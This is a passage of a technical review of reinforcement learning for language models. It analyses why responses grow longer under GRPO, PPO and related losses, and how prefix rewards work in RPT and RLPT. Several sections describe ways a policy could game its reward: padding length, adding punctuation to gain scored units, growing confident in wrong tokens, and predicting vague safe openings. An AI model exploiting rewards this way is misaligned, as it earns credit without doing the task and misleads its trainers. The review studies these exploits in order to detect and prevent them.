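Segment rewards beat a single reward per answer by 4 to 7 points on all three models. They also produced the longest responses in the table for each model. Responses were only 4% and 2% longer than with a single reward for two of the models, but 16% longer for Phi-3.1-mini. They were 41% to 85% longer than the starting models' responses.

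On Arena-Hard, the benchmark of difficult requests, Phi-3-mini's answers were shorter with segment rewards than with whole-answer rewards (593 tokens against 623), but the other two models' answers were longer (585 against 524, and 616 against 513). Yin and colleagues base their claim about length hacking on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were much shorter with segment rewards than with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, its answers averaged 2,626 characters on AlpacaEval. Those rewards were given to pieces of text split at punctuation, including commas and colons, so the model could gain another scored unit by adding a comma, though the experiment doesn't show that it learned to do so.

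### Do repeated sentences get low rewards?

Yin and colleagues say their segment-level reward model keeps the policy from repeating itself. As evidence, they show an answer about earthquakes that keeps repeating one sentence about tectonic plates. Their model gives the repeated sentences consistently low rewards, while a token-level model still gives high rewards to some words in them.

This is a single example, and the paper doesn't count how often its policies repeat themselves or measure rewards for repetition across many answers. A low reward may not be enough to discourage repetition. The worthless steps in Gao and colleagues' runs also scored low, but still raised the total. Repeated segments lower the total only if they fall below zero after normalisation, and the shading can't show whether they do. A better test would insert repetitions into a few hundred ordinary answers and compare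 the total rewards before and after.

Yin and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that overly long texts from training typically contained a few segments with very negative rewards, but they don't report how many texts they examined or whether those segments were repetitions.

### Removed or redistributed?

Two further experiments on Phi-3-mini swapped the two types of reward model. In the first, the ordinary whole-answer reward model scored every segment. Responses shrank to 691 characters, less than half their length at the start of training, and the win rate fell to 14.39%. The same reward model had led to responses of 2,164 characters when it scored each answer only once. It had never learned to score unfinished answers, so it may have rated most of them poorly, and when negative scores are summed, stopping early gives a higher total.

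How a segment's reward is assigned to its tokens also affects length. Responses were 18% longer when the whole reward went to one token than when it was spread over all of them (2,666 characters against 2,257), although the total reward was the same. Yin and colleagues think the zeros on the remaining tokens dilute the strongly negative segments that would otherwise discourage long answers. Giving the full reward to every token in the segment magnifies those negative rewards, and responses shrank to 1,795 characters.

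The second swap is the most informative about the length preference itself, because the segment reward model scored each finished response by the average of its segments, so having more segments did not directly raise the score. Responses still grew from 1,473 to 2,079 characters, nearly as long as with an ordinary reward model, and the win rate was almost the same (27.15% against 27.05%).

Averaging can still favour longer answers, because more text dilutes a weak opening, just as easy steps dilute a bad step. Some of the growth in length was probably worthwhile, since the length-adjusted win rate also rose. But these runs show no sign that learning rewards for segments removed the preference for longer answers. That preference then strengthened, weakened or, in the run with 691 characters, reversed, depending on how the rewards were normalised, summed and spread over tokens.

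## Why do responses grow longer when only correctness is rewarded?

R1-Zero's responses kept growing throughout training, and several groups that applied the same method to other models saw the same growth. A reward model can learn to favour length from its preference data, but that can't explain these results, because a verifiable reward gives every correct answer 1 regardless of the response's length.

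Researchers have traced the growth to the way GRPO averages its loss, to the fact that longer reasoning more often ends in a right answer, and to how PPO handles problems that the model keeps failing. If the growth comes from the averaging, a developer can remove it by changing a line of code, but if longer reasoning helps the model, shortening it reduces accuracy.

### GRPO's division by response length

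GRPO averages first over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. If we leave out the limits on the size of each update and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy's parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $o_i$ is one of the $G$ responses to prompt $q$ and $|o_i|$ is its number of tokens. Each token therefore gets a weight of $\hat{A}_i/|o_i|$. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 per token if it has 1,000.

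Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* against dividing by response length. The standard derivation multiplies the log-probability of the whole response by its advantage. Since that log-probability is a sum over tokens, every token should get the full advantage. Dividing by length makes training discourage long wrong responses less than short wrong ones, and encourage short correct responses more than long correct ones.

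These two effects oppose each other, so the division doesn't necessarily make responses longer on average. Suppose the policy can write only four responses to a prompt, all equally likely. Two are right, with 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two are wrong, with the same two lengths. The short right response gains as much probability as the short wrong one loses, and the same is true of the long pair. Right answers get shorter on average and wrong answers get longer, but the overall average length stays the same.

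The average length does rise if the wrong responses include some very short ones. In the next table, the right and wrong responses both average 1,000 tokens, but the wrong ones vary more. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so a response becomes more likely if its weight is above the average weight. That average is −0.0021 under GRPO and 0 if all responses share one divisor.

| Response | GRPO weight per token | Probability under GRPO | Weight with one shared divisor | Probability with one shared divisor |
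|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | rises | +0.001 | rises |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | rises | +0.001 | rises |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | falls | −0.001 | falls |
| Wrong, 1,900 tokens | −0.0005 | rises | −0.001 | falls |

Under GRPO, the long wrong response becomes more likely despite its advantage of −1, because the update pushes the short wrong one down much more, and the average length rises. With a shared divisor, both wrong responses become less likely and the average length doesn't change. A real policy generates text token by token and has many more possible responses, so the example can show the direction of the effect but not its size.

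*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues more simply that hard training sets lengthen responses because more of the responses are wrong. But having more wrong responses isn't enough, because the positive and negative advantages still balance. If one response in eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones −0.38. In the simple picture above, hard problems lengthen responses through the division only if wrong responses to them are very short more often than right ones are.

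### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues call their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

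Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Reward and length rose together in both runs, as they had for R1-Zero. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and they report no loss of accuracy.

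A similar difference appeared with Llama-3.2-3B after extra training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length both increased, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

The two runs used the same reward and the same kind of problems, so this is good evidence that the loss affects response length. But responses still grew without the division by length, so that division can't be the whole explanation. Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the division by length alone.

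PPO runs can have the same bias. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, when a model learns to predict existing text. Pre-training programs pack text into blocks of fixed length, so dividing by that length affects every token equally. Two of the five programs came from attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, so the growth in those runs doesn't show that reasoning lengthens without a bias in the loss, even though they used a different algorithm.

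The bias should be strongest when a policy learns from only right or only wrong responses, because nothing then offsets it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared these two kinds of training and repeated the comparison with the algorithm from Liu and colleagues. The accuracy trends were the same, so the division can change length without explaining why one kind of training works better than the other.

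### DAPO's average over all tokens

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training Qwen2.5-32B to reason at length. The model's longest responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO penalised only weakly because it spread the penalty over so many tokens. The policy also learned too little from each token in good long responses.

DAPO adds up the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by their total number, so a token in response $i$ gets the weight

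$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_1| + |o_2| + \dots + |o_G|}$$

This weight depends on the response's advantage but not on its length, as in the last two columns of the table. A 1,900-token response has 19 times the total weight of a 100-token one, whereas under GRPO the two have equal total weight.

With GRPO's average, response length and the policy's uncertainty about the next token both rose in what Yu and colleagues call an unhealthy way. They say that the new average made training more stable and the growth in length healthier, but it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%. However, the recipe already included a penalty on overlong responses by then, so the new average had less excess length to correct.

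DAPO doesn't remove every effect of length. Its divisor is the same for all responses to one prompt but larger for prompts that draw long responses, so each token counts for less on those prompts. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both methods as heuristics that only partly reduce the length bias, and proposes learning the token weights instead.

### Longer reasoning is more often right

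Responses can also grow through selection. If long responses are correct more often than short ones, they will be rewarded more often, and training will make them more likely. This can happen even when neither the reward nor the loss includes a length term.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they could follow this growth in length step by step. The model has to give the product of a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. The pre-training text contains long solutions, which write the running product after each number, and short solutions, which give only the final product.

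Small models trained from scratch on this text soon learned the long solutions, because each step takes only one multiplication. They did not learn to multiply 50 numbers in a single step, so when they wrote a short solution, they guessed the answer and were right half the time.

Let $p$ be the share of long solutions in the text. The models reproduced this share when they sampled responses, so a response was long and right with probability $p$, and short and right with probability $(1-p)/2$. If training keeps only the right responses, the share of long ones becomes

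$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The share of long responses rises from 25% to 40% after one round, then to 57%, 73% and 84%, as the odds of a long response double each round. Short responses become less common only because half of them are wrong.

The experiments followed this pattern. One model learned from pre-training data with 50 numbers per problem and long solutions 25% of the time. When it always picked its most likely next token, it wrote one-token answers and did no better than chance. After a short period of reinforcement learning, it wrote all 50 running products and was right every time. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simplified linear model, where the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically as long solutions become rarer.

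Responses grew longer under all three algorithms tested, GRPO, REINFORCE and STaR. The REINFORCE and STaR losses, as written in the paper, don't divide by response length. STaR trains only on correct responses, so its growth can't come from a weak penalty on long wrong ones. Selecting correct responses is therefore enough to make responses longer, at least in a task where long solutions are much better than short ones.

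Tsilivis and colleagues also tried more realistic tasks, including multiplying five-digit numbers. For school mathematics, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions after removing the reasoning from 95% of them. With GRPO training, the model then quickly matched the accuracy of one fine-tuned on complete solutions, and its responses got longer. Accuracy and length kept rising after that, and the responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. This fits the selection account, but GRPO's division could have added to the growth in length.

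Selection can only strengthen reasoning that the policy already sometimes produces. In the hardest multiplication setting, with seven-digit numbers and only 10% long solutions, the model never learned the long method in pre-training, and reinforcement learning didn't fix this. Large base models seem better prepared. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced phrases like "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning.

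However, that kind of checking isn't always useful, and responses can grow longer without becoming more accurate. R1-Zero's responses included self-checks more often than the base model's did, but Liu and colleagues found that responses with these checks weren't necessarily more accurate. In the product task, some runs that began reinforcement learning too early produced longer responses but never learned to solve the problem.

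### Why a length penalty can fail early and work later

If long reasoning is the only method a model has, penalising length could stop it from learning the task. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on lists of 15 numbers, adding a third, medium-length kind of solution that skips every other running product. Long and medium solutions each made up 10% of the pre-training text. Models learn the medium solutions more slowly than the long ones because each step combines two new numbers instead of one.

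They then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer minus a penalty for length:

$$r = \mathbb{1}\{\text{right answer}\} - 0.4\,\frac{|y|}{d}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $d$ is the number of inputs, here 15.

The result depended on how much pre-training the model had received. After 50,000 pre-training iterations, it could already solve the problem with medium solutions, and the penalty made it accurate and brief. Without the penalty, it was just as accurate but wrote a mixture of long and medium solutions. After only 5,000 iterations, the model hadn't learned to write medium solutions. Reinforcement learning still worked without the penalty, producing almost entirely long solutions, but it failed with the penalty.

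Even with the penalty, a long solution that is always right earns more on average (about 0.6) than a one-token guess (about 0.47). But the penalty shrank the gap from 0.5 to 0.13, so early in training the reward much less strongly favored the method that worked. A smaller penalty might have been safe, though Tsilivis and colleagues report only this one.

This is a toy task, and it's unclear how to recognise the equivalent point when training a large model. Still, the result is a reason to delay a length penalty until the policy has a shorter method that works.

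### PPO on problems the model never solves

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that responses grow longer because the model fails to solve problems. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned the same reward, −0.5, but responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did.

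Their explanation depends on how PPO assigns credit. A value model predicts the final reward after each token, and PPO passes any surprise at the end back to earlier tokens. A setting called $\lambda$ determines how quickly the surprise fades. At the usual value of 0.95, each step back from the end reduces it by 5%. If $R$ is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction, and the earlier predictions hardly change, the average loss for a response of $T$ tokens is roughly

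$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

When $R$ is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. When the model succeeds, $R$ is positive, and shorter responses have the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the model fails and shorter ones when it succeeds.

The falling loss is weaker evidence than they suggest. PPO computes its loss on responses the policy has already written, and the update changes the probabilities of their tokens. The formula gives longer failures a smaller loss whatever made them longer, so the correlation doesn't show that the loss caused the growth.

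The argument is stronger when made for individual tokens. When a response fails, PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 assigns most of the penalty to the last few tokens, including the end-of-response token, so the policy becomes less likely to stop at that point. This effect is weaker in longer responses because the implementation divides the loss by the response length $T$.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in open-source PPO programs. Without it, the formula above would be $-R/(1-\lambda)$, which doesn't depend on length. So the two explanations overlap far more than the dispute between the papers suggests. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response increases the number of loss terms as well as the divisor. This is true of the total loss, but Liu and colleagues are concerned with the weight on each token, and they found that responses grew less when they changed the divisor.

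The effect should also fade as the value model learns. On a problem that always earns −0.5, the value model should learn to predict −0.5, and $R$ should approach zero. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that $R$ keeps the same sign as the reward.

Under GRPO, responses instead shrank to fewer than 80 tokens on problems that the model never solved. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model remained, and responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of that penalty. Constant failure therefore can't explain growth under GRPO. It can't explain growth under DAPO either, because DAPO discards any prompt whose responses are all wrong or all right.

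When the model could sometimes solve the problems, responses became shorter under both PPO and GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues trained a distilled model on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%, and in every case length fell as accuracy rose. This is consistent with the growth in R1-Zero's responses, because the distilled model had already learned to write very long reasoning that could be shortened, whereas R1-Zero began as a base model.

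### Does longer reasoning raise accuracy on the same problems?

Correct responses tend to be shorter than incorrect ones. On MATH-500, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Fatemi and colleagues found the same pattern in models without long reasoning, and they take it as a sign that concise reasoning is more accurate. But hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so the pattern could appear even if every extra token improved accuracy.

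A fairer test keeps the problems the same and changes how much the model writes. Fatemi and colleagues came close by giving the distilled model a second round of PPO on eight MATH problems it could sometimes solve. The table compares the model before and after that round.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
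| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, and the paper describes accuracy as maintained or improved. All of the gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on the three mathematics tests. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Most of the removed tokens were unnecessary, but the mathematics results suggest that some were helping.

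The gain on MMLU-STEM may not come from shorter reasoning either. The second round also penalised responses without a boxed answer, so the model may simply have become better at ending with an answer the scoring program could read.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) ran a more systematic comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters, and for each model they varied only the method or strength of length control. This gave them sets of policies with different average response lengths, which they tested on the same four mathematics benchmarks. They repeated the experiment with one of the models on two programming benchmarks.

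Accuracy usually rose with length, reached a peak, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best policy trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy trained without one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. But for Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised policy, so the longest responses aren't always past the peak.

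They also sampled many responses to each problem and checked whether the most frequent answer was right. The accuracy of the most frequent answer kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. At the longest settings, a smaller share of the samples gave the most frequent answer.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model answers two problems ten times each. With shorter reasoning, it is right nine times on the first problem and twice on the second, so 55% of its responses are right, and its most frequent answer is right only on the first problem. With longer reasoning, it is right six times on the first problem and four times on the second, and its wrong answers are all different. Now only 50% of its responses are right, but its most frequent answer is right on both problems.

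Whether longer reasoning helps can depend on how people use the model. Someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one may benefit from reasoning that is too long for someone who samples only once.

Nohara and colleagues interpret the result as samples scattering around an increasingly correct answer. Truncation could also produce part of this pattern. A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer counts as wrong and falls outside the group with the most frequent answer, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Their training runs had a limit of about 16,000 tokens, which isn't far above the longest average response length. The length penalties may also have changed what the policies learned in ways unrelated to length.

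Another approach is to compare short and long responses from the same model to the same question. Nohara and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Su and colleagues that did this and found that very short and very long responses were both less likely to be right.

The evidence for longer reasoning mostly comes from models that start with short responses. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised its length limit, and Xin and colleagues improved a mathematics model by rewarding moderate length. The evidence against it mostly comes from models that already write thousands of tokens. We should expect both results if accuracy rises to a peak as responses lengthen and then falls. Where the peak falls depends on the model and the problems, so a length that is useful for one model may be wasteful for another.

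### How much of the growth does each explanation account for?

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the growth in a single run. The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO comes closest. In those runs, GRPO's two divisions explain the difference in length between the algorithms, but not the growth that remained under Dr. GRPO. The difference appeared mainly after the reward began to level off, and it was substantial in wrong responses.

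The best explanation for the remaining growth in Dr. GRPO's responses is that the extra length was useful, because the growth happened while the reward was rising and selection can lengthen responses without any division by length. But this is an inference from a toy task to mathematics problems, and the responses could have grown for some reason that nobody has isolated.

PPO's response to constant failure probably explains the least of the growth in length. It applies when PPO runs with $\lambda$ below 1, the program divides by response length, and the model rarely or never solves the problems. Even then, much of the effect comes from the division. It may have contributed to the growth in PPO reproductions of R1-Zero, but not in R1-Zero.

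DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so its responses could have grown longer both because longer reasoning was useful and because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. The jump in accuracy at the higher length limit suggests that some of the extra reasoning was useful. To learn how much of the growth was useful, someone would have to repeat the run at a similar scale without the division, then compare response lengths between the two runs separately for right and wrong answers.

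## Does accepting any correct beginning of a reference text create new risks?

Rewarding correctness requires problems with known answers, which are scarcer than ordinary text. Two methods from 2025 create such problems from ordinary text by hiding the end of a document and prompting the policy to reason about what comes next before predicting it. The hidden text serves as the known answer.

Nobody has to write or label an answer, but the policy determines how much text it predicts, so the reward needs a rule for predictions that stop early or run long. Both methods use a prefix reward, which rewards a prediction of any length if it matches the beginning of the hidden text.

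### Matching the next token byte by byte

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) introduced the first method, RPT. At each chosen position in a text, the policy writes its reasoning and then puts its prediction of the next token in a box. One example in the paper begins "Electric force grows with charge", and the next token is " size", with a leading space.

The policy may put several tokens in the box, or a string that isn't a token at all. The program therefore compares bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. Let $\bar{y}$ be the prediction in bytes, $l$ its length, and $\bar{x}_{\ge t}$ the true text from position $t$ onwards. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of lengths at which a token of the true text ends. The reward is

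$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar{y} = \bar{x}_{\ge t}[1:l] \text{ and } l \in \mathcal{L} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The example text continues " size and decreases". If each word with its leading space is one token, the tokens end after 5, 9 and 19 bytes.

| Prediction | Bytes | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| " size" | 5 | 1 | Matches one token |
| " size and" | 9 | 1 | Matches two tokens |
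| " size or" | 8 | 0 | Differs from the text |
| " si" | 3 | 0 | Stops inside a token |
| A single space | 1 | 0 | Stops inside a token |

The last row shows why the rule needs token boundaries. Many English tokens begin with a space, so without them a policy could answer most prompts with a single space and get the full reward. The rule also gives an empty prediction no reward, because no token ends after zero bytes.

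Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the easiest of three validation sets, the trained model predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly. The starting model got 41.6% when it predicted tokens directly and 3.3% when it reasoned first. Much of the gain over 3.3% probably comes from learning what the task requires, since rewording the prompt alone varied the starting model's accuracy between 3.0% and 6.0%. The gain over direct prediction is more meaningful, at about 3 to 4 points on all three sets.

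They also tried a reward that checks only the first predicted token. It performed about as well as the prefix reward, though they give no figures. How the reward handles longer predictions therefore seems to matter little when the segments are single tokens.

Another variant gave a reward of 1 for a right token and, for a wrong one, a reward equal to the probability the model had assigned to it. A policy that is 90% sure of a wrong token then gets 0.9, almost as much as for the right one, so it could raise its reward by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Dong and colleagues tested a version that gives these rewards only if at least one of the eight responses to a prompt is right, which would limit the problem. This version performed about as well as the other variants, but Dong and colleagues don't report whether confidence in wrong tokens rose.

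### From tokens to sentences

In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole sentences with a method called RLPT. They took documents from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and online discussions, and added question-and-answer data for mathematics. A standard program split the text into sentences and dropped the very short ones. Each remaining sentence became a target for the policy to predict.

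The policy is trained on two tasks. In autoregressive segment reasoning, it is given all the text before the target sentence and predicts what comes next. In middle segment reasoning, it is also given the sentence after the target and fills the gap. In both tasks, the policy reasons first and then writes its prediction between special tags. The reward depends only on the tagged text.

A byte comparison would reject almost every sentence-long prediction, because people can express the same meaning in many ways. Li and colleagues therefore used a generative grader. Its first version applied a strict reward, which was 1 only if the prediction meant exactly the same thing as the target sentence.

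The later version uses a prefix reward. The grader receives the prediction and several sentences of the real text, starting with the target. It is instructed to judge whether the prediction matches the beginning of that text in meaning, regardless of wording, and to output only a score of 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues trained better policies with graders that explained their judgements, so this format may sacrifice some accuracy for speed.

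### Why the strict reward rejected correct predictions

To compare the two rewards, suppose the policy has read "Four pens cost 12 euros" in a short document, and the hidden text continues "Ana pays with 20 euros. The change is 8 euros." The table shows the scores a grader should give if it follows its instructions.

| Prediction | Strict reward | Prefix reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana hands over 20 euros. | 1 | 1 |
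| Ana pays with 20 euros, so her change is 8 euros. | 0 | 1 |
| Ana pays with 20 euros, so her change is 12 euros. | 0 | 0 |
| Ana pays. | 0 | 1 |
| The change is 8 euros. | 0 | 0 |

The second prediction contains no mistake, but the strict reward rejects it because it covers two sentences of the hidden text. Li and colleagues found that their model often predicted more than one sentence at a time. They attribute this to the uneven amount of information in sentences, some of which held a single formula and others the complete solution to a subproblem. The policy can't predict where each sentence of the hidden text ends.

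Their paper says that the strict reward led to numerous "false positives", but the problem they describe is correct predictions that received no reward. Those are false negatives, so the term is presumably a slip.

These rejections waste training data and can also train the policy against correct predictions. Suppose a policy makes four correct predictions, two of them one sentence long and two of them two sentences long. Under the strict reward, GRPO gives the one-sentence predictions an advantage of +1 and the two-sentence predictions −1, so training discourages a correct continuation for being too long. If all the predictions are two sentences long, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

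An alternative is to cut the text into more even segments. Li and colleagues tried having a language model extract single reasoning steps, but saw no clear improvement over splitting the text into sentences, so they kept the sentences and relaxed the reward instead.

The paper compares the two rewards by plotting training reward, response length and validation accuracy throughout training. It reports that the strict reward disrupted training and improved the model's mathematics only slightly. With the prefix reward, training was more stable, responses were longer, and accuracy on mathematics problems was higher.

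Accuracy on mathematics problems is better evidence than training reward for comparing the two runs, because the test was the same for both while the reward rule was different. Any prediction that satisfies the strict reward also satisfies the prefix reward, so the same policy would score at least as high under the prefix reward without having learned anything.

### What pays under a prefix reward?

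A prefix reward favours short predictions, even though it accepts longer ones, because a longer prediction is less likely to be entirely correct. If the policy has a 0.7 probability of predicting each sentence correctly, given that it got the earlier ones right, the probability that the whole prediction is correct is 0.70 for one sentence, 0.49 for two and 0.34 for three.

The next table compares the expected reward under four rules. The third rule gives a reward of 1 for each sentence, but only if the whole prediction matches. The fourth gives a reward of 1 for each sentence up to the first mistake.

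| Sentences predicted | Strict | Prefix | Per sentence, if all match | Per sentence before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.77 |

Under the prefix reward, predicting one sentence is best, whatever value replaces 0.7 and however the sentences are related. If a three-sentence prediction is correct, its first sentence alone would also have been correct and earned the same reward of 1. If the grader makes no mistakes, adding sentences can therefore lower the reward but never raise it.

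Because of this difference, GRPO steadily pushes the model toward shorter predictions. If the model predicts one sentence in half its responses to a prompt and three in the other half, the short responses get an average advantage of about +0.36 and the long ones about −0.36.

The third rule behaves differently because each extra sentence raises both the possible reward and the risk of losing everything. If each sentence is right with probability $p$, going from $k$ sentences to $k+1$ pays as long as

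$$k < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p$ at 0.7, the limit is 2.33, so the policy does best by writing three sentences. With $p$ at 0.9, it does best by writing nine or ten. Under this rule, the policy would write its longest predictions on the most predictable text, including passages it has memorised.

Under the fourth rule, as with a reward for recall, a policy never loses reward by continuing. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) found that rewarding the whole correct beginning of a policy's own solution can lead to step inflation.

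*SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training on hard problems, also rewards a correct beginning but fixes its length in advance. The policy answers a given list of $m$ sub-questions before the main question. Each sub-answer gets credit only if it and all the earlier ones are right, so the policy can't get credit for a later answer it guessed. The method then divides the credit by $m$. Since the list is given, the policy can't increase its reward by adding to it.

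### Predictions shorter than a sentence

The prefix reward also accepts predictions that are shorter than the target sentence. In the example with Ana, the strict reward rejects "Ana pays" because it leaves out the amount, but the prefix reward accepts it as a correct beginning. If the policy can predict those two words with 95% certainty and the whole sentence with 70%, predicting only the two words has the higher expected reward.

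RPT requires at least one token, and its filter for hard positions removes many tokens that are easy to guess. RLPT's prompt asks for the next sentence, but the grader's instructions don't require a complete one, so a policy could learn to predict an opening with little specific content.

In one response printed by Li and colleagues, the policy had to continue a calculation of a Fourier transform, a standard operation in mathematics. It combined the results so far, considered whether the text would treat zero as a special case, and then predicted a sentence containing the final formula. To earn the reward with less risk, a policy could have predicted only that the next step combines the results. That prediction would probably match the beginning of the real sentence, but the policy wouldn't need to work out the formula.

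This exploit could also stall training. If every response earned a reward of 1 for a safe opening, the training reward would be high and flat while the policy stopped improving.

The benchmark results make it unlikely that RLPT collapsed in this way. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved per attempt. Every version first received supervised training on following instructions.

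| Further training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| RLPT | 87.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Verifiable rewards | 89.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| RLPT, then verifiable rewards | 90.6% | 29.9% | 29.0% |

RLPT raised accuracy on all three tests, and some of its advantage remained after training with verifiable rewards. A policy that had learned only to write safe openings would be unlikely to improve this much.

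It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from predicting text with a prefix reward. The added question-and-answer data may account for part of it, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same data with ordinary next-token prediction. Dong and colleagues did include such a model for RPT. Ordinary training on the same text cut the starting model's accuracy on problems with checkable answers from 51.2% to 10.7%, while RPT raised it to 56.3%. But that starting model already reasoned at length, and ordinary training on text without such reasoning may have taught it to stop. Qwen3-4B-Base had only a short round of instruction training, so ordinary training might have affected it differently.

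### Why did responses get longer?

RLPT's responses were longer under the prefix reward than under the strict reward, which seems odd if a prefix reward favours short predictions. One explanation is that the strict reward had kept predictions short, because it gave no credit for a correct two-sentence prediction and the prefix reward does. Predictions could therefore be longer than in the strict run even though one sentence remains the best choice under both rules.

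Ending this penalty can explain only a small difference in response length. Two or three extra sentences might add a hundred tokens, while a whole response could run to 8,192. If the responses in the two runs differed by many hundreds of tokens, most of the difference must be in the reasoning.

Reasoning could have grown longer because it became more useful. Under the strict reward, a well-reasoned prediction could still fail because the author had put a full stop in an unexpected place, which even long reasoning couldn't reliably predict. Under the prefix reward, success depends more on the content. If longer reasoning leads to better predictions, training would then favor it, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' multiplication task.

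Some of the growth may also have been unrelated to the reward. Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length, and this alone can make responses longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, also reports that responses kept growing under a loss averaged over tokens, regardless of problem difficulty.

Li and colleagues say that the prefix reward improves performance in mathematics by enabling longer responses. Their comparison supports the claim that the prefix reward worked better, but it doesn't show that length was the reason, because a cleaner reward could separately improve the policy and lengthen its responses.

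Response length and prediction success do not always rise and fall together. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. The reward depended only on the final choice and the format. After about 23,000 training steps, responses suddenly became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The length then fell to nine tokens, just enough for a correctly formatted answer, and the reward recovered to roughly its earlier level. For this policy, the reasoning had apparently contributed little to the predictions.

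A few measurements would narrow down the explanation for RLPT. Its preprint doesn't give separate lengths for reasoning and predictions, or the number of sentences the predictions covered. Without any new training, researchers could also rescore the strict run's predictions with the prefix reward to see how many correct ones the strict reward had rejected.

To test whether length itself helped, they could train with the prefix reward while holding responses to the average length of the strict run. If accuracy stayed high, the gain would have come from the better signal. Lower accuracy would suggest that the extra tokens helped, although a tight limit could also lower accuracy by cutting off responses before they reached a prediction.

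### How wrong would the grader have to be?

The calculation in favour of short predictions assumes that the grader rejects wrong ones. If it accepts some wrong predictions, and accepts long ones more easily than short ones, longer predictions could get more reward.

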